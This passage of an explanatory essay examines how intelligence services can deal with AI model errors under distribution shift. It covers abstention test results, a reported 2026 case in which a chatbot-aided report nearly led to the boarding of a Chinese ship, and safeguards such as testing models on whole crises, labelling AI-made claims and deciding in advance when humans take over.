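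A learned score clearly helped the smaller model. The full method also chooses between thresholds by measuring how unfamiliar an input is, but this made little difference. The larger model exceeded the target less often with the simpler score. With a 5% target, the full method refused to answer almost every shifted case, so it made few errors but had no practical use.

Abstention also could not prevent a model's confident errors. On two of the test sets with unfamiliar topics, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's most confident answers were wrong.

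One of the additional tests resembles an unprecedented event. The researchers removed the correct option from the list, leaving only wrong answers. The full method declined to answer in only 40% of these cases with the smaller model and 41% with the larger one. The larger model's figure ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs. A service that sorted reports this way might classify a cut undersea cable as a border clash if it had no category for cable damage.

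Giving models a "none of the above" option may work better. In a test where half of the requests fitted none of the listed categories, the untuned models were only four or five percentage points less accurate than on familiar tasks, because they often chose that option correctly. Real surprises make up far less than half of all reports, so false alarms could still be a problem.

### Updating the model

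SHIFT-JEV can also retrain a model on cases from the new conditions. It mixes in some older cases so that the model stays accurate on them, and keeps the update only if it improves accuracy on new cases and lowers accuracy on old ones by no more than five percentage points. After several shifts, the smaller model reached 70.5% accuracy, higher than with the other retraining methods tested. The larger model was 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than with the other methods, because SHIFT-JEV rejected some useful updates.

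Each update used 560 new cases with known answers, including those used to check the result and set a new threshold. If one new war began worldwide each month, collecting that many cases would take almost 47 years.

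## What should an intelligence service do when its models may be wrong?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had written the report with help from an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the ship's cargo (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

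Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave the chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public information and secret intercepted signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials took a closer look at the evidence, found the error and called off the operation.

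This account relies on four unnamed CNN sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, and the Pentagon did not comment. Three Democratic senators have asked for investigations, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

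We also don't know why the chatbot was wrong, so we can't be sure this was a case of distribution shift. The manifest may have listed a material unlike anything in the chatbot's training data. But the chatbot could also have invented a detail about a common material, or the intercepted signals could have been misleading. An out-of-distribution detector might have helped in the first case, but probably not in the others.

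The procedural failure is clearer. The second use of AI made the claim look more reliable without adding any evidence. Nobody seems to have checked the claim against the original documents until the military was about to act on it.

### What AI can offer strategic warning

In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints or their consequences, partly because conflict data is scarce and inconsistent. Most collections contain hundreds of samples at best, and the researchers would like tens of thousands of conflicts and other instability events. If one new war began each month, collecting 10,000 would take more than 800 years, so most of the events would have to be much smaller, such as protests. A model trained mostly on these smaller events might fail on a major war, as FourCastNet failed on strong cyclones after training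 on weaker ones.

The other obstacle is that crises depend on the decisions of individuals. Leaders hide their intentions and sometimes act on impulse. People whom no intelligence service is watching can also start a crisis, as a Tunisian fruit seller did in 2010 when he set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

Balakrishnan and colleagues identify two more promising uses. AI could use more data to track indicators of conflict risk more accurately, and it could help analysts work out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. They compare these uses to monitoring dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without predicting when someone will strike a match.

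Using a model to work out what could follow a shock does not require predicting the shock, but conditions afterwards may still differ from those in the model's training data. After a coup, for example, a language model could quickly list ways the army might split. Even if the model's probabilities were inaccurate, the list could be useful because analysts could start looking for signs of each outcome.

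The study also cites press articles about two successes: the company Rhombus Power, which used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, a US military system said to have predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. To judge these systems, we would also need to know how often they predicted attacks that did not happen, since a system that predicts an attack every day will never miss one.

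The verdict probably still holds in late 2026, but it is less certain because the best AI systems have since caught up with top human forecasters on questions about current affairs. Those questions include few surprises, though, and no public test appears to have shown that any system can reliably predict the outbreak of war. A classified system might do better without outsiders knowing.

Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as one piece of data rather than as finished intelligence, and comparing several models. Comparing models works best if they make different mistakes. If three models each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same attack only 0.8% of the time. If they learned from the same data, that figure could be close to 20%.

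### Test models on whole crises

An intelligence service can estimate how a model will behave in a new crisis by withholding whole past crises from its training data and testing it on them. Splitting individual months at random does not achieve this. If 80% of months go into the training data, then for a test month from the middle of a long war, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the months next to it is in the training data. The model can then score well by predicting that a war in its training data will continue.

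The best evidence for this kind of test is the FourCastNet experiment, in which only the storms withheld from the training data revealed the model's weakness. The results also depended on whether the researchers had withheld strong storms from one ocean or from all of them. An intelligence service could likewise withhold a single naval crisis to test a model on a new example of a familiar kind, then withhold all naval crises to test it on a kind absent from its training data.

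The test should also include tense periods that ended peacefully, so that false alarms count against the model. Even then, the results will be imprecise because there are few crises to test on. If a model gives warning of 12 out of 20 withheld crises, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That is precise enough to reject a model that almost never gives warning, but not to choose between two fairly good ones.

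A service cannot withhold past crises from a commercial language model that has already trained on them, so it has to test such a model on new events.

### Record what the model learned from

Each model should come with a record of the outcomes it can predict and the dates, regions, sources and sensors in its training data. Analysts can then compare a new case with the record. In the Air Force's target-recognition test, for example, they could have compared the new sensor angle with those in the training data.

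Training data are harder to check for commercial language models. Voutaz (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, points out that these models were trained on an enormous amount of web text of unverified quality. A service that cannot get a full list of sources can still record the model's version and the date when its training data end.

The service should also record the age of the information it gives a model. The three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing CNN, said that the strike hit a school in February 2026 and killed nearly 200 people, and that the early findings of an investigation pointed to outdated information in the preparation of the target list. How much AI contributed is not established.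 A rule requiring a fresh check of any old record before it goes onto a target list would help whether a person or a program selected the target.

When a service retrains a model, it should also keep the old version. Voutaz illustrates a method that adds a new model to a group whenever the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, without replacing the existing ones. The older models could help if conditions later returned to normal, as they did for the spam filter that kept relearning which words were not signs of spam.

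Someone also has to monitor the model once it is in use. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage continuous monitoring after deployment, but officials for three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would do it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too small a sample to show how common the problem is.

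### Decide in advance when people take over

Voutaz warns that generative AI "always delivers a result". Some systems can decline to answer, but the tests of SHIFT-JEV and of image models on heavily clouded images suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should decline.

Some of the rules for handing a case to a person should therefore not depend on the model's confidence. A service could require a person to take over if an input falls outside the range of the training data, if a monitor has raised an alarm, or if acting on a mistake could be disastrous. For example, it could forbid any boarding operation based on an AI-made claim until a person had read the original documents. That check might have exposed the error about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. The service would need such a rule even if its model were accurate, because most alarms about something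 as rare as a nuclear shipment could still be false.

The service also needs enough people to take over. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports a day, checking about 5% of them took analysts 42 hours. If a crisis raises the share to 40%, the work takes 333 hours, which requires about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. The rules should therefore specify which reports analysts check first, and the rest should stay marked as unchecked.

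Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest involving people later in the process, which would free staff for other work. This makes sense for routine reports, but someone who joins at the end may see only a polished document and not the evidence behind it. Ynetnews reports that experienced officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to work quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

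An intelligence service could have analysts judge a random sample of cases before they see the model's answers. This would help them keep their skills and show whether their judgement is better than the model's. Handing a case from the model to an analyst is useful only if the analyst is likely to do better, and people also struggle with unprecedented events.

### Keep some indicators outside the model

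An indicator list sets out observations that analysts have agreed in advance to treat as signs that an event is more likely. For an invasion, it might include field hospitals near the border or shipments of blood. The list should include observations that the model does not use, so that one faulty source cannot make both wrong.

In the border example, the model gives a 14% chance of attack whenever troops mass. Suppose states send blood supplies to the border before half of the attacks that follow a massing, but during only 1% of the massings that don't lead to an attack. If analysts see such a shipment, the chance of attack rises to about 89%. The model would still give 14%, because troop movements are its only input.

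An opponent can try to fake or hide indicators, so the most useful ones take substantial resources to fake. False radio traffic is easy to produce, but sending large amounts of blood to the border as a bluff uses up a supply that spoils within weeks. Communications data can provide other indicators. Voutaz notes that even when messages are encrypted, analysts can study who communicates with whom and look for changes over time. But little research exists on detecting lasting shifts in such networks.

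The evidence for indicator lists is mostly indirect. Experts consulted by Balakrishnan and colleagues thought tracking indicators would be very useful, but they were giving an opinion, not reporting a test. Analysts also must keep revising the list, because an indicator of the last war may be irrelevant to the next. A list written in advance at least makes it harder to dismiss a warning sign after it appears.

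### Assign someone to argue the opposite

Services sometimes assign an analyst to argue against the prevailing view. This does not always produce real disagreement, as the Israeli army's red teams showed before the attack of 7 October 2023.

If an analyst objects to everything, her objection to a particular forecast is not evidence against it, since she would have objected anyway. Others have to judge her reasons instead, so she should propose explanations they can check. If troop massings have doubled, she might argue that governments are bluffing. Bluffing governments would probably make demands while their troops were massing and spend little on field hospitals, and analysts could look for both. With the Chinese ship, she could have asked what else the manifest's description might refer to.

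Balakrishnan and colleagues think generative AI could help analysts test hypotheses, partly because it is less prone to some human biases. A chatbot can quickly widen a discussion by suggesting ten explanations in a minute. But language models learn from human writing and can repeat human mistakes. If analysts ask a chatbot to criticise its own claim, the criticism may contain the same error. It is safer to use a different model, along with a person who can read the original evidence.

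### Keep AI-made claims marked

In the Chinese-ship episode, officials didn't learn until late that a chatbot had produced the claim about the cargo. They could have learned this earlier from a label on the claim. The label should stay with the claim whenever someone rewrites the report, and should identify the tool, the evidence it used and the person who checked the result.

A single label for AI use across the whole document would be less useful. Readers would soon ignore it if it appeared whether AI had corrected a report's spelling or identified a ship's cargo. Such a label could be common, since more than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

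Labels on individual claims also help prevent double counting. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components. A source reports that it is, and such a report is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The chance rises to 17%. A second, independent source of the same quality would raise it to 80%, but if the second report merely repeats the first, the chance should stay at 17%. Such repetition could easily happen if a chatbot searches a database that already contains one of its own mistaken claims.

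The US National Archives tells agencies to keep a record of their use of AI and its results when they rely on it for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. These records help investigators after a mistake, but they do not let a commander see which sentence in a report came from a chatbot. American agencies have no single set of standards for verifying AI output, according to experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

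The three senators want standards that ensure no circulated intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No procedure can guarantee that, because the people who check the claims also make mistakes. A more achievable standard is that readers can identify every AI-made claim and trace it to its evidence.

### When a warning is right but nobody acts

Better models do not help if decision-makers ignore them. According to Report, CNN reported that before the strike on Minab, American commanders disregarded a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date. If so, the information needed to question the target was available, and a more accurate forecast would have made no difference.

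Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, note that many theories attribute intelligence failures to causes outside the intelligence services, such as policymakers who are unreceptive to warnings. A correct warning can also come too late. Britain received an accurate warning before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, but the invasion still surprised policymakers. The warnings about Ukraine in 2022 did not prevent Russia's invasion, but Kern and colleagues say they are widely considered a success because policymakers were not surprised.

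Analysts therefore have to balance certainty against time. If evacuating an embassy takes five days, a warning ten days before a possible invasion that puts the chance at 20% is more useful than one three days before that puts it at 90%. In the earlier embassy example, evacuation was justified once the chance exceeded 3.3%, so a minister who waited for near certainty would have acted far too late.

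Ministers and analysts could agree in advance on what to do at each level of risk, such as booking aircraft at 1% and evacuating above 3.3%. Cheap, reversible steps make false alarms easier to tolerate. But these thresholds depend on the probabilities being reliable, which they may not be after a distribution shift. An alarm from a monitor should therefore also trigger some steps, such as collecting more intelligence, even if the model's forecast has not changed.

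### Are the signals always there?

After a surprise attack, investigators usually find information that pointed to it. The political scientist James Wirtz coined the phrase "First Law of Intelligence Failure" for the idea that such information is always available beforehand. The idea draws on Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which described real signals hidden among irrelevant ones, and on the 9/11 Commission's argument that American agencies had failed to connect separate pieces of information. If this law is true, better analysis could in principle give warning of every surprise.

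Kern and colleagues looked for warning signs of intelligence failure in declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, the years before the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, they applied one method to find cables with unusual content, which might be isolated signals, and another to find changes in the overall pattern of cables, which might reveal connections between them. They then compared the periods before the two failures with earlier periods that they treated as successes. Neither kind of sign was consistently more common before the failures, and the researchers concluded that useful indicators are not always available.

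The comparison with earlier periods is important because investigations often look only at what came before a disaster. Suppose an investigator finds ten cables from the month before a revolution that seemed to predict it. If every quiet month also contained about ten such cables, analysts could not have used them to tell that this month was different, even though missing them looks like a serious failure.

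Still, the study is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. An unusual cable is not necessarily informative, and the best warning may be an ordinary sentence about troop movements. Out-of-distribution detectors have the same weakness. State Department cables also leave out much of the secret intelligence that other agencies collected, and the study covers only two cases.

Kern and colleagues also seem to use two standards. In their hypotheses, they treat equal numbers of signals before successes and failures as support for the First Law, but in their abstract they treat the lack of a consistent increase before failures as evidence against it. They describe the work as a proof of concept and argue that dividing intelligence into successes and failures is misleading.

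Some crises begin with a sudden decision that leaves no earlier trace, so the claim that signals are always there is hard to defend. Other crises do leave signals, as when Israel obtained Hamas's invasion plan. An intelligence service cannot know which kind it will face next, so governments also need precautions that work without a warning. An embassy with a few weeks of food and a rehearsed evacuation plan, for example, is safer even if nobody predicts the war.
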